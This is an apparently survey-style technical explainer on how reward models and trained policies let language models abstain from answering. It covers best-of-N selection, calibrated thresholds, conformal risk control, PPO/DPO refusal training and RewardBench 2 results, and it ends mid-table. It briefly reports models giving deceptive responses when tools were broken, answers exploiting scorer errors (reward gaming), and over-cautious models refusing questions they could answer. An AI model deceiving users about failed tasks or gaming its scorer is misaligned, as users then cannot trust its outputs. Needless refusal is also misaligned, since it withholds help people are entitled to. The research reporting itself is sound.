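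Assuming independence makes the example more extreme than most real cases, because samples from one policy often repeat the same mistake and receive similar scores. If all 64 answers were identical, the chance would stay at 10%. Extra samples also help on questions that the policy sometimes gets right. If it is right 5% of the time, 64 independent attempts have a 96% chance of including at least one correct answer, which the scorer can then pick out. But a larger N also makes it more likely that some answers will exploit the scorer's mistakes.

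### A score with a meaningful zero

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, give the scorer a fixed point of reference by changing the choice that raters make. Their raters may reject every answer, an "outside option" borrowed from economists' models of consumer choice. The reward model gives rejection a score of 0, and the probability that a rater picks answer i is:

exp(Rᵢ) / (1 + Σ exp(Rⱼ))

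Here Rᵢ is the answer's score, the sum covers all the answers shown, and the 1 is exp(0), because rejecting every answer has a score of 0. A score above 0 means a rater is more likely to accept the answer than to reject everything. The constant c(x) can no longer take any value, because adding 2 to every answer's score on a question would predict fewer rejections. But the zero represents what raters find acceptable, so it corresponds to factual correctness only if the raters check the facts.

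They also worked out how to raise the threshold with N. They collected answers to hard prompts, on which the policy rarely produced anything acceptable, and computed F(s), the share of those answers that scored s or less. The threshold τ for the best of N answers then satisfies:

F(τ)^N = F(0)

If 90% of single answers to hard prompts score below 0, the threshold for N = 10 is the score that 98.95% of them fall below. The last column of the table above shows this calculation. In the experiment, the threshold rose from 0.26 at N = 4 to 0.75 at N = 32.

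That experiment used film reviews rather than factual questions. A small model with 270 million parameters continued the reviews, a sentiment classifier counted positive continuations as acceptable, and simulated raters supplied the preferences. With the threshold left at 0, the number of unacceptable texts that passed rose from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32, even as average quality improved. Rho and Lee then sampled 32 texts in two batches of 16, raised the threshold after the first batch, and stopped as soon as a text passed. This cut the number by 70%, to 63.

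Rho and Lee's published figures don't quite agree. They report that 88% of the texts passed at N = 32 were acceptable, so 210 failures would imply about 1,750 passed texts, but they describe a test on only 1,000 prompts. The result is in the direction the theory predicts, but its size is uncertain.

Training on comparisons between answers to different questions could also make scores comparable across questions. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that neither the Bradley–Terry model nor a classifier requires both answers to share a prompt. If a rater compares "1927" with "Alfred Deakin", the two questions' constants no longer cancel, and training would penalize a scorer like Scorer B for its mistake. Raters would have to judge which answer does better by its own question's standard, which is less natural than choosing between two answers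 to one question.

### Setting a threshold on held-out questions

Developers who already have a pairwise reward model usually work with its scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration layer to convert the scores into probabilities wherever a system needs confidence estimates.

To calibrate the scores, a developer collects questions with reference answers that neither the policy nor the scorer saw in training. The developer runs the complete system on them and records each winning answer's score and whether the answer was correct. The developer then fits two numbers, a and b, so that σ(a × score + b) matches how often answers with that score were correct. The system releases an answer if this probability exceeds the break-even value for the chosen penalty L, which is 0.75 when L = 3, and declines otherwise.

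The developer should calibrate on the answers that best-of-N selects, using the same N that the system will use. Best-of-N tends to pick answers whose scores are too high, so a score of 1.6 for the best of 64 answers is weaker evidence of correctness than the same score for a single sample. A calibration layer fitted to single samples would therefore overestimate the probability that the selected answers are correct.

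Calibration of this kind also can't make scores comparable across questions. It assigns the same probability to every answer with the same score, so with Scorer B it would still rate "Alfred Deakin" slightly above "1927". Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried to fix this by giving the calibration layer a second input, the average score of other generated answers to the same prompt. On held-out prompts, this changed the average helpfulness of the selected answers by between −0.011 and +0.018 points, which is no clear improvement over the raw scores.

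The new questions may also differ from those used for calibration. Terven and colleagues compared a learned selector with reinforcement learning, calibrating the selector on TriviaQA and applying it without adjustment to Natural Questions. This is a more realistic test than holding out part of the same dataset, because users' questions rarely match the ones a developer has collected.

### What conformal methods guarantee

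A threshold that worked on 100 calibration questions may have worked partly by luck. Conformal methods allow for this by choosing a slightly stricter threshold, which gives a guarantee that holds for any finite number of questions.

*Pause and Reflect* (2026) applies a version called conformal risk control to language models that may abstain. Each question counts as a loss of 1 if the system gives a wrong answer, and 0 if it answers correctly or refuses. The user chooses a maximum average loss α. For a system that releases or withholds one answer per question, the standard rule takes the lowest threshold for which:

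(wrong answers released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration questions. With 99 questions and α = 5%, the threshold may let through at most four wrong answers. With fewer than 19 questions, even a threshold that let through no errors would fail the test, and the system would have to refuse everything.

The guarantee is that the chance of a wrong answer to the next question is at most α. It holds even if the scorer is uncalibrated or poor, though a poor scorer leads to a higher threshold and more refusals. The calibration questions and the new question must be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. A random split of one dataset satisfies this, but calibrating on trivia and then answering medical questions does not. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also tunes thresholds on held-out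 data but does not claim conformal validity, and cites this kind of shift as one reason it could fail.

The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound, because α limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including refused ones. Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, answers 100 and gets 40 of those wrong. Its error rate over all questions is 4%, within a 5% limit, but its selective risk is 40%. *Pause and Reflect* notes that a system that always abstains meets the limit trivially. The limit also applies only to the average over questions, so a system can meet it while making many more errors on one topic than on others.

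The more thresholds a developer tries on the same calibration questions, the more likely one is to pass by chance. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) tests a fixed set of 24 thresholds and corrects for testing that many. Its scorers include an outcome reward model, a reward model that grades each step of a solution, several prompted LLM judges and a trained classifier. To avoid testing a scorer on its own training data, the method divides the calibration questions into four parts and scores each part with a model trained on the other three.

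Some conformal methods withhold parts of an answer instead of the whole. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) explains that these methods split the text into claims, score each one and remove those with low scores. They set the cut-off so that the expected loss stays below α. For the Canberra question, such a system could keep the statement that parliament moved there from Melbourne and remove a doubtful year. The paper's own method applies the calibration earlier, when sampling from the language model, by favouring high-confidence responses.

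### Stopping before the answer is finished

All of these systems generate complete answers before deciding whether to show one, which wastes computation when a model writes pages of reasoning on a problem it will get wrong. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer that can decline partway through an answer.

Their scorer is a small two-layer network that reads the language model's internal activations. During training, it learns to estimate, from every position in a solution, the probability that the finished answer will be correct. The scorer updates this estimate as the model writes, and the system stops and declines as soon as the probability falls below a threshold. They reward a correct answer with 1, a wrong answer with 0 and a refusal with a value between them. By Ravikumar's formula, the break-even probability then equals the reward for refusing,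 so they use that value as the threshold.

Davidov and colleagues prove that, with perfectly accurate probabilities, this rule never gets a lower average reward than answering everything. It also does at least as well as checking once at a fixed point, unless solutions that look hopeless early can recover before that point. In that case, stopping as soon as a solution looks hopeless loses the ones that would have recovered.

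They tested the rule with two open models from 2024 on OlympiadBench, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Phi-3 solved 16% of the problems when it answered them all. When the system declined to answer 90% of the problems, 64% of its remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the other methods they tried. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative.

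These accuracies come with very low coverage. Phi-3 correctly answered 6.4% of all the problems, less than half as many as when it attempted everything. Whether that is an improvement depends on the penalty for errors. With a penalty of L = 1, answering everything scores an average of −0.68 points per problem and declining 90% scores +0.03. With no penalty, answering everything scores higher, at 0.16 compared with 0.064.

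## How is a reward model used to train refusals, and does training beat selecting?

Filtering uses the scorer to check each answer and catch the wrong ones. A policy trained with the scorer can learn to refuse by itself, so it doesn't need the scorer once people are using it. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used one reward model for both filtering and training, which allows an unusually direct comparison. The policy was Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model that Meta released in 2023.

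### One reward model, two uses

Cheng and colleagues started with TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with reference answers. They asked the policy each question ten times and labelled the question known only if all ten answers were correct. A program counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer, a check that agrees with human graders about 90% of the time on this dataset. By this standard, 45% of the 11,313 test questions counted as known.

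Llama-2-7b-chat hardly ever admitted ignorance, and best-of-N can return a refusal only if the policy produces one. The team therefore began with supervised training on half of the training questions. For known questions, the target response was one of the policy's own correct answers, and for unknown ones it was a fixed refusal sentence.

They then sampled responses to the other half from this partly trained policy and formed preference pairs. They ranked a correct answer above a refusal for known questions, and a refusal above a wrong answer for unknown ones. The policy gets the Canberra question right only a quarter of the time, so that question would almost certainly count as unknown, and its pair would rank "I don't know" above "1913". The reward model learned when a refusal is better than an answer, but it was not directly trained to choose between two answers, because no pair compared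 a correct answer with a wrong one.

The team started the reward model as a copy of the partly trained policy and trained it on the pairs with the usual pairwise loss. For best-of-10, they sampled ten responses to each test question and returned the one with the highest score, whether it was an answer or a refusal. For PPO, they trained the policy to raise its score from the same reward model, then took one response from it per test question. They also trained a policy on the pairs with DPO.

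The main measure was the truthful rate, the share of questions that the model either answered correctly or refused when the label was "unknown". The table shows percentages of all questions. The last row follows from the share of unknown questions in each test set.

| Method | Correct answers, TriviaQA | Warranted refusals, TriviaQA | Truthful rate, TriviaQA | Truthful rate, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
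| Prompt asking for "I don't know" | 37.36 | 29.58 | 66.93 | 61.47 |
| Supervised training | 28.57 | 46.19 | 74.75 | 69.92 |
| PPO | 35.90 | 40.57 | 76.47 | 65.21 |
| DPO | 39.30 | 38.59 | 77.89 | 66.51 |
| Best-of-10 | 38.37 | 40.59 | 78.96 | 67.95 |
| Refusing everything | 0 | 54.95 | 54.95 | 75.35 |

Supervised training made the model too cautious. It refused known questions in 19% of all cases and gave far fewer correct answers than with prompting alone. Compared with the supervised model, best-of-10 produced almost ten percentage points more correct answers but 5.6 points fewer warranted refusals. PPO and DPO had similar effects. A plausible reason is that supervised training only gives the model responses to copy, whereas the preference pairs for known questions explicitly mark a refusal as the worse response.

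Selecting therefore beat training on TriviaQA, by 2.5 points over PPO and 1.1 over DPO. But best-of-10 generated ten responses per question, while the trained policies generated only one. Cheng and colleagues also report a single result for each method, so the small gap between best-of-10 and DPO could be chance. The DPO result also depended on a small additional supervised loss. Without it, the truthful rate dropped to 66.14%, partly because the model sometimes garbled the fixed refusal sentence that the grading program searched for.

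### Why the order reversed on Natural Questions

Cheng and colleagues also tested the trained models on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of questions that people had typed into Google. The policy could answer only a quarter of them correctly. This time, supervised training beat all three methods that used preference pairs. Compared with supervised training, best-of-10 gained 4.6 points in correct answers but lost 6.6 points in warranted refusals, while PPO gained 7.2 and lost 11.9. Cheng and colleagues attribute the reversal to preference training, which makes a model more likely to answer. This helps when the model can answer nearly half the questions correctly, but hurts when it can answer only a quarter.

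The truthful rate also favours refusals on this dataset. A model that refused every question would score 75.35%, higher than any method Cheng and colleagues tried. This is partly because the labels are strict. A question that the policy gets right nine times in ten still counts as unknown, so refusing it earns full credit. The results on Natural Questions are therefore better evidence of how often each method refuses than of how well it chooses what to refuse.

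Questions from ALCUNA, a dataset about invented entities, have a similar problem, because no model could know the answers. Best-of-10 refused 98.3% of them, and PPO refused 92.7%.

### Reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, trained the same Llama model with a method they call reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback. The feedback comes from checks of what the policy knows instead of from human raters. They wanted a reward model that would rank a correct answer above a refusal and a refusal above a wrong answer, and they chose each pair according to how many of the policy's sampled answers were correct:

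| Sampled answers | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | correct answer | refusal |
| Some correct | correct answer | wrong answer |
| None correct | refusal | wrong answer |

Under these rules, the Canberra question would usually produce a pair that ranks "1927" above "1913" and contains no refusal. Such a pair trains the reward model to tell the two answers apart, but doesn't directly train it to judge whether a policy that is right one time in four should refuse.

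These rules need reference answers. Xu and colleagues had them for arithmetic, which a calculator can check. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they deliberately used agreement among the sampled answers instead of references. If more than half of the answers agreed, they paired an answer with a refusal and ranked the answer higher. If fewer than half agreed, they ranked the refusal higher. A policy that wrote "1913" every time would therefore train the reward model to prefer "1913" to "I don't know".

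The reward model was trained first on ordinary helpfulness data and then on the new pairs. The first stage alone left it biased against refusals. On GSM8K problems beyond the policy's ability, it scored the refusal above a wrong answer in only 27% of pairs. After the second stage, it did so in 65%. On problems the policy could solve, however, the share of pairs in which it scored the correct answer above a refusal fell from 95% to 71%.

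Xu and colleagues then trained the policy with PPO against this reward model. The table gives percentages of test questions, calculated from their published rates. The last column gives the score per 100 questions at L = 1. The "agreement" rows show a selector that samples several answers and refuses when they disagree.

| Test | Method | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
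| Arithmetic | original model | 36.1 | 59.4 | 4.5 | −23.3 |
| Arithmetic | supervised training | 52.4 | 37.8 | 9.8 | +14.6 |
| Arithmetic | agreement | 37.9 | 20.1 | 42.0 | +17.8 |
| Arithmetic | knowledge feedback | 31.9 | 11.9 | 56.2 | +20.0 |
| TriviaQA | original model | 58.9 | 38.8 | 2.3 | +20.1 |
| TriviaQA | knowledge feedback | 50.1 | 18.1 | 31.8 | +32.0 |
| GSM8K | original model | 24.6 | 73.8 | 1.6 | −49.2 |
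| GSM8K | supervised training | 4.7 | 15.5 | 79.8 | −10.8 |
| GSM8K | agreement | 20.1 | 22.9 | 57.0 | −2.8 |
| GSM8K | knowledge feedback | 17.0 | 40.4 | 42.6 | −23.4 |

On arithmetic and TriviaQA, the policy avoided many errors and lost relatively few correct answers. It also refused harder problems more often. It refused about 4% of additions, which it could usually do, and about 90% of multiplications, which it usually got wrong.

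The trained policy did much worse on GSM8K, where it still answered more than half of the problems and got 70% of those wrong. Xu and colleagues nevertheless rank it above supervised training there, because their combined "reliability" score gives more weight to accuracy when a model refuses often. At L = 1, supervised training scores higher. As on Natural Questions, the more cautious model did better on harder questions.

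The arithmetic experiment also included PPO with no learned reward model; a program gave the ternary rewards of 1, 0 and −1 instead. That policy answered 27.6% of the questions correctly and 32.4% wrongly, far worse than the policy trained on the learned scores. This is surprising, since the program had the right answers. One possible reason is that the reward model had already been trained on 10,000 labelled arithmetic questions, while PPO used only 3,000 more as prompts. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation, so the result doesn't show that a learned scorer is generally better than a reliable check.

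### The 2026 comparison on Qwen3-14B

Both of those studies used a model from 2023. In October 2026, Terven and colleagues compared training with selecting on Qwen3-14B, using a score that depends on a stated confidence threshold τ. A correct answer scores 1 − τ, an error scores −τ, and a refusal scores 0, so answering has a higher expected score than refusing only when the probability of being correct is above τ.

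In the selection method, the original model produced one answer to each test question, and the correctness classifier trained on 8,000 marked answers estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The system released the answer if that probability was above the threshold τ. A baseline that required fewer resources used the original model's own calibrated estimate instead.

For the training route, they tried four variants of reinforcement learning, in which the prompt stated τ and a program checked each answer against the reference. The variants differed in three details:

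- Variant A compared responses in groups of four, and B, C and D in groups of eight.
- In A and B, each question always came with the same threshold. In C and D, it came with 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 in turn.
- In D, the penalty stayed at 0.75 whatever threshold the prompt stated.

They trained the classifier and ran each variant with three random seeds. The tests used 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and 500 from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions without supporting documents. The table averages results over two thresholds not used to train the policies, 0.65 and 0.85. Selective risk is pooled over all answers given.

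| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA selective risk | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open selective risk | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Variant A | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.009 | 12.8% | 55.6% | −0.038 |
| Variant B | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.001 | 12.5% | 54.1% | −0.036 |
| Variant C | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
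| Variant D | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 | 23.4% | 58.5% | −0.077 |
| Model's own calibrated estimate | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Refusing everything | 0% | undefined | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the learned selector answered more questions than the baseline filter and got fewer of its answers wrong. Its score was higher with every seed, and the 99% interval for the improvement runs from 0.010 to 0.026. At a threshold of 0.65, both systems answered about 40% of the questions, but the selector cut selective risk from 23.0% to 16.2%. Almost all of the gain in coverage came from the stricter threshold of 0.85, where the baseline answered two of the 2,000 questions and the selector answered 20.9%, with a selective risk of 11.3%.

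Terven and colleagues also tested whether the selector did better simply because it had more labels. They used the same 8,000 labels to readjust the original model's estimate, without letting it learn anything new about the answers, and the estimate's results barely changed. The selector had become better at ranking answers, scoring a correct answer above a wrong one 85% of the time, compared with 78% for the original estimate.

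All four trained policies scored far better than the untrained model with the same prompt, so reinforcement learning taught them to refuse. Terven and colleagues could not establish a benefit from larger groups, varied thresholds or a varying penalty. Variant C beat D by 0.051 and 0.075 with two seeds and lost by 0.019 with the third, and the intervals for all three comparisons include zero. Even C, the best variant, scored lower on average than the baseline filter, which required fitting only two numbers.

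That doesn't settle whether training is worse than selecting. Each policy trained on only 504 questions, because the team had halved the number to save time, while the selector learned from 2,000. The twelve reinforcement-learning runs took 23.7 hours in total, or about two hours each, and the three selector runs took 1.9 hours, or under 40 minutes each. Both methods had small budgets. The policies also had no supervised warm-up to show them how to refuse. Wei and colleagues reported gains from a ternary reward using different data and a different way of checking answers.

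On NQ-Open, every method scored below zero, so refusing every question would have been better. Exact matching somewhat exaggerated the selector's shortfall. After Terven and colleagues corrected the answers they had reviewed by hand, the selector's score rose to −0.004 (95% interval −0.015 to 0.006). The selector may be no worse than refusing everything, but there is no evidence that it is better.

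### Cost, diversity, transfer and the threshold

Once training is over, the policy takes the least computation to run, because it generates one response per question. A selector like the one in the Qwen3-14B test adds one scoring step, while best-of-10 needs ten responses and ten scores. Xu and colleagues estimate that their agreement method took ten times as much computation per question as the trained policy, because it sampled five answers and used a second model to extract the result from each. But the agreement method scored higher on their reliability measure, with 62.3 versus 56.5 on arithmetic and 44.6 versus 41.5 on GSM8K.

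Selecting takes less compute to set up than training. Cheng and colleagues trained their reward model on four GPUs and used 32 for PPO. Selecting is therefore attractive for a system with few users, while a heavily used system can spread the compute used for training over many more questions.

Training can also make the policy's samples more alike, because it moves probability towards responses that already score well. If PPO made the Canberra policy write "1913" every time, even a hundred samples would never include "1927", so a good selector couldn't choose it. A filter applied to the original policy could still choose "1927" if it was sampled. None of the three studies measured how much diversity training removed. After reinforcement learning, choosing among many samples in GopherCite worked slightly less well for short factual questions but better for requests for explanations.

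A lack of variety among the responses in a group can also weaken the training signal. Terven and colleagues compared each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. If all the responses are answers, raising τ from 0.65 to 0.85 lowers every reward by 0.20, so each reward's difference from that average stays the same. The four Canberra responses include one correct answer, two wrong answers and one refusal. The refusal earns 0.32 more than the average of the other three at τ = 0.65, and 0.52 more at τ = 0.85. The policy can therefore learn directly from the stricter penalty only if it sometimes refuses during training. Terven and colleagues don't claim that this explains their uneven results.

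Neither selecting nor training transferred well to new questions. On Natural Questions, refusing everything would have scored higher than both the selecting and the training methods in the 2024 and 2026 studies, under the scoring each study used. On GSM8K, where Xu and colleagues had trained without reference answers, the agreement method and the trained policy both scored below zero at L = 1.

A selector is easier to repair, because a developer can recalibrate it on a few hundred marked questions from the new source without changing the policy. In the Qwen3-14B test, recalibration would fix only part of the problem, because it doesn't change how the selector ranks answers. The selector also ranked answers less well on NQ-Open, where a correct answer outscored a wrong one 79% of the time.

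Changing the policy is a problem for both routes. When Cheng and colleagues did supervised training on Llama with labels made for other models, its truthful rate on TriviaQA fell from 74.75% to 69.0% with one model's labels and 61.9% with another's. PPO could cause a milder mismatch between labels and policy as the reward model's labels become outdated.

The clearest advantage of selecting is that the threshold is easy to change. When Terven and colleagues raised τ from 0.65 to 0.85, the selector's coverage on TriviaQA fell from about 41% to 21%. Coverage fell by only 2.0 percentage points for Variant C, which was trained with several thresholds, and by 2.2 points for Variant D, whose penalty never varied. On a smaller set of 200 questions, raising τ from 0.60 to 0.95 cut the selector's coverage from 45.7% to 1.3%, and Variant C's from 29.8% to 24.5%. The trained policies had learned to refuse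 some questions, but they hardly adjusted to how bad a mistake would be.

However, a trained policy can learn to adjust how cautious it is. Cheng and colleagues made eleven versions of their training data, ten with different cut-offs for what counts as known and one in which every response was a refusal. They put a matching confidence level before each question and combined all the versions for supervised training. Users could then adjust the model's caution by changing the number in the prompt. The model reached a truthful rate of 75.91% on TriviaQA and 72.30% on Natural Questions, the highest of any method they tried on Natural Questions. It also matched or slightly beat separate models trained for individual cut-offs. The method uses no reward model and generates a single response.

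Most of the reward schemes leave this choice to the developer. Jha and colleagues control the trade-off between accuracy and errors by changing the reward for refusing, which requires retraining for each setting. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which concerns models that search for information, sets a separate refusal reward for each question. Before this training begins, it estimates the chance p that the model will answer correctly. The basic refusal reward is 1 minus the product of p and a "courage" factor, with a penalty subtracted if the model refuses too often in a batch. Adjusting the courage factor changes how readily the model refuses, but only after retraining.

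### What developers disclose about rewarding refusals

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company gave gpt-5-thinking, a deployed model that reasons before answering, tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it could not complete them. Some were coding tasks that needed a network connection or hardware that the model didn't have. In others, OpenAI had disabled the browsing tool or removed something essential from the request, such as the image in question.

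These tasks avoid the hardest part of labelling, which is estimating what the model knows. OpenAI created the obstacle, so it knew an admission was warranted. The description doesn't specify whether a reward model, an LLM judge or a program gave the reward.

OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor, o3. The share of deceptive responses fell from 61% to 11% when browsing tools were broken, and from 87% to 9% when an image was missing. The improvement was smaller on AbstentionBench, where the model declined 53% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 44% for o3. That figure doesn't measure how often the model declined questions it could have answered.

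On SimpleQA without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of questions correctly and 40% wrongly. It didn't attempt the other 5% or so, while o3 attempted almost every question. OpenAI doesn't attribute this difference to the rewards for admitting that a task is impossible, so it may have other causes.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) adds unanswerable questions to GRPO training and rewards the model both for refusing and for the quality of the clarification that follows. For the question about parliament's move to Perth, a useful clarification would be that the move never happened. A model that has learned only to say "I don't know" would leave the user believing that it did.

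Without rewards of this kind, later training can undo earlier progress. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The final stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check, made the model less likely to refuse when it should.

More recent documents describe models' results in more detail than the rewards used to train them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes better alignment partly to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning", which is too general to show whether the changes involved honest refusals. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 was more accurate than Opus 4.8 but made slightly more false factual claims, and that it sometimes confidently gave answers it was unsure of. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1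 abstained less often than Mythos 5 when asked factual questions without access to sources. It gave more correct and more wrong answers, and its net score was slightly lower.

OpenAI has used a reward model to train a related kind of honesty in an experimental version of GPT-5. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a news report on the research, the model responded to a request and then wrote a "confession" about how well it had followed the instructions and where they were unclear. A reward model scored the confession for completeness and accuracy. Scoring a model's account of its own response is a different task from judging whether it should have refused to answer.

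## How well do reward models tell correct answers from wrong ones?

Selecting and training both depend on a scorer that rates correct answers above wrong ones. Researchers test this on questions with known answers. The scorer rates several answers to each question, and its accuracy is the share of questions on which the correct one scores highest. This measures only how well it ranks answers to the same question, which isn't enough to set a threshold score for releasing an answer.

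### RewardBench 2's factuality questions

Malik and colleagues included 475 factuality questions in RewardBench 2, all from people's real conversations with chatbots. Each comes with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so guessing would score 25%.

Nine language models, ranging from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to GPT-4o, wrote the answers. They wrote some answers normally, so any errors were their own, and others under instructions to include subtle factual errors. GPT-4o labelled each answer accurate or inaccurate, and the team used these labels to assemble sets of four. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set. The team dropped the roughly 30% of sets where its pick disagreed with GPT-4o's labels.

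Natural errors were harder for reward models than planted ones. The team mixed 213 sets of natural errors with 269 of planted ones (slightly more than the 475 in the final count) because a test made only of natural errors would have been too small. One wrong answer to the cricket question mentions a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes, which reads like a planted error and takes little knowledge of cricket to reject. Some tests use only planted errors. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the wrong answers in the chat part of RM-Bench, another benchmark, are GPT-4o's responses to 129 prompts with errors inserted. A policy's own mistakes are natural ones, so tests of this kind probably overstate how well a scorer would catch them.

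### What the labels can show

A high score on these questions means that a scorer agrees with GPT-4o and Claude. If both models make the same mistake, a scorer that judges the answer correctly is marked wrong. Dropping the sets on which the two models disagreed makes the remaining labels more reliable, but also removes many of the questions on which accuracy is hardest to judge. The labels for planted errors are better supported, because the model that wrote the answer was instructed to get something wrong.

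The benchmark also suggests that a verdict depends on the prompt. Malik and colleagues kept only the sets on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the label, yet the same model scored 73.3% when they tested it as an LLM judge on the finished questions. A likely reason is that the check asked which answer was most accurate, while the test asked for the best answer or for a rating from 1 to 10, and a model can apparently identify the accurate answer but still prefer another.

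Human labels wouldn't remove the uncertainty. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) looked at answers that several people had each rated for correctness from 0 to 4. For 42% of the answers, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The table gives accuracy on five parts of RewardBench 2, where chance is 25% on each. The 2025 columns come from the 21 leading scorers that Malik and colleagues list. The 2026 columns come from *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as an LLM judge, first with a plain prompt and then with a written guide to judging each kind of question.

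| Part of the benchmark | Median of 21 scorers, 2025 | Highest of the 21, 2025 | Plain judge, 2026 | Judge with guide, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 76.2 | 87.2 | 69.1 | 84.4 |
| Answering the question asked | 94.2 | 98.4 | 88.6 | 92.3 |
| Safety | 92.2 | 96.9 | 68.0 | 96.4 |
| Mathematics | 70.5 | 89.8 | 70.7 | 84.7 |
| Following precise instructions | 45.0 | 66.3 | 45.0 | 76.1 |

Leading scorers are much better at detecting off-topic or unsafe answers than false ones. A good average can hide this, so a developer who wants honest refusals should check the factuality score separately. Small differences in factuality scores mean little, because the margin of error with 475 questions is about four points. The 2026 scores also aren't strictly comparable with those from 2025, because Yue and colleagues used 100 of the questions to write the guide and tested on the other 375.

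The guide can't have contained the answers to those 375 questions, yet it raised factuality by 15 points. A smaller judge, Qwen3-8B, rose from 52.2% to 64.3% with the guide. Some of the plain judge's errors must therefore have come from how it judged rather than from gaps in its knowledge. The judge may also have learned from the guide what this benchmark's planted errors look like. Asking DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write fresh criteria for every question lowered its score to 65.0%. Yue and colleagues attribute this to the judge writing the criteria before it sees the answers, so the criteria can miss the claims on which the answers differ.

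A scorer's accuracy also depends on its training data. Malik and colleagues trained scorers from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two collections of preference pairs. Training on the Tülu collection gave 75.4% on factuality and 76.2% on staying on topic, while training on the Skywork collection gave 62.5% and 92.3%. But GPT-4o chose the preferred answers in the Tülu data and also made the first round of labels for the benchmark, so part of the 13-point lead on factuality could be agreement with GPT-4o.

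### Tests with checkable answers

PPE Correctness and JudgeBench use questions with objectively correct answers, so their labels don't depend on a model's opinion. As Wang and colleagues describe them, PPE Correctness has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, and JudgeBench has 620 pairs of responses, 350 written by GPT-4o and 270 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The PPE Correctness prompts come from two sets of knowledge questions and from tests of mathematics, programming and instruction following. In JudgeBench, the task is to identify the correct response in each pair, and guessing would score 50%.

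The strongest scorer in one paper's comparison was Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, from 2025, with 75.1% on PPE Correctness and 73.4% on JudgeBench. The paper's own 2026 scorer reached 63.8% and 58.6%. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, that scorer got 55.8%, while two older models used as judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 51.6% and 52.3%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

These scores look low next to RewardBench 2, and the gap is larger than it appears because the formats differ. The same Skywork scorer gets 79.9% of RewardBench 2's factuality questions right, where the correct answer must outscore three wrong ones. In each of the other 20.1%, between one and three wrong answers outscore the correct one, so overall the scorer ranks a correct answer above any given wrong one between 80% and 93% of the time. On JudgeBench it does so 73% of the time. JudgeBench includes reasoning,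 mathematics and code, so the comparison is rough. But both responses in a JudgeBench pair come from the same strong model and probably read equally well, as in best-of-N.

### Does a better score lead to better answers?

RewardBench 2 scores mostly predict how well reward models choose answers in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had a Tülu model write 16 answers to each question in seven public tests, then had each of 113 reward models pick one. The correlation between the reward models' results and their RewardBench 2 scores was 0.87, and the factuality part of the benchmark predicted the results best.

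There are two reasons for caution. First, the benchmark predicted two of the seven tests less well, and one of them was PopQA, a test of short factual questions that is the closest of the seven to the subject here. Second, the team deliberately used a fairly weak policy. Stronger policies got so many of their 16 answers right that the choice of scorer made less difference, and the tests stopped correlating even with one another.

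More samples don't always help. On PPE Correctness, Wang and colleagues found that their scorer's choices kept improving as the number of candidates grew, from 51.2% correct with two to 57.6% with 32. Some other scorers levelled off or got worse, as a wrong answer more often received the highest score.

Their scorer draws 32 possible scores for each answer, where an ordinary one gives a single score. If the runner-up often outscores the winner across these draws, the choice is uncertain, and the system can withhold it. Withholding the most uncertain 30% of choices raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard knowledge questions, from 60.9% to 62.9%. Accuracy would have reached 87% if every withheld choice had been wrong. On mathematics, accuracy rose from 50.8% to 57.0%. The draws gave some indication of which choices were unreliable, but very little on knowledge questions.

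A reward model with a higher benchmark score can give worse results when used for training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same Tülu policy with PPO, and the table shows five of them. The last two columns are averages over general tests, and the policy scored 54.1 before PPO.

| Model the scorer was built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
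| Tülu | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
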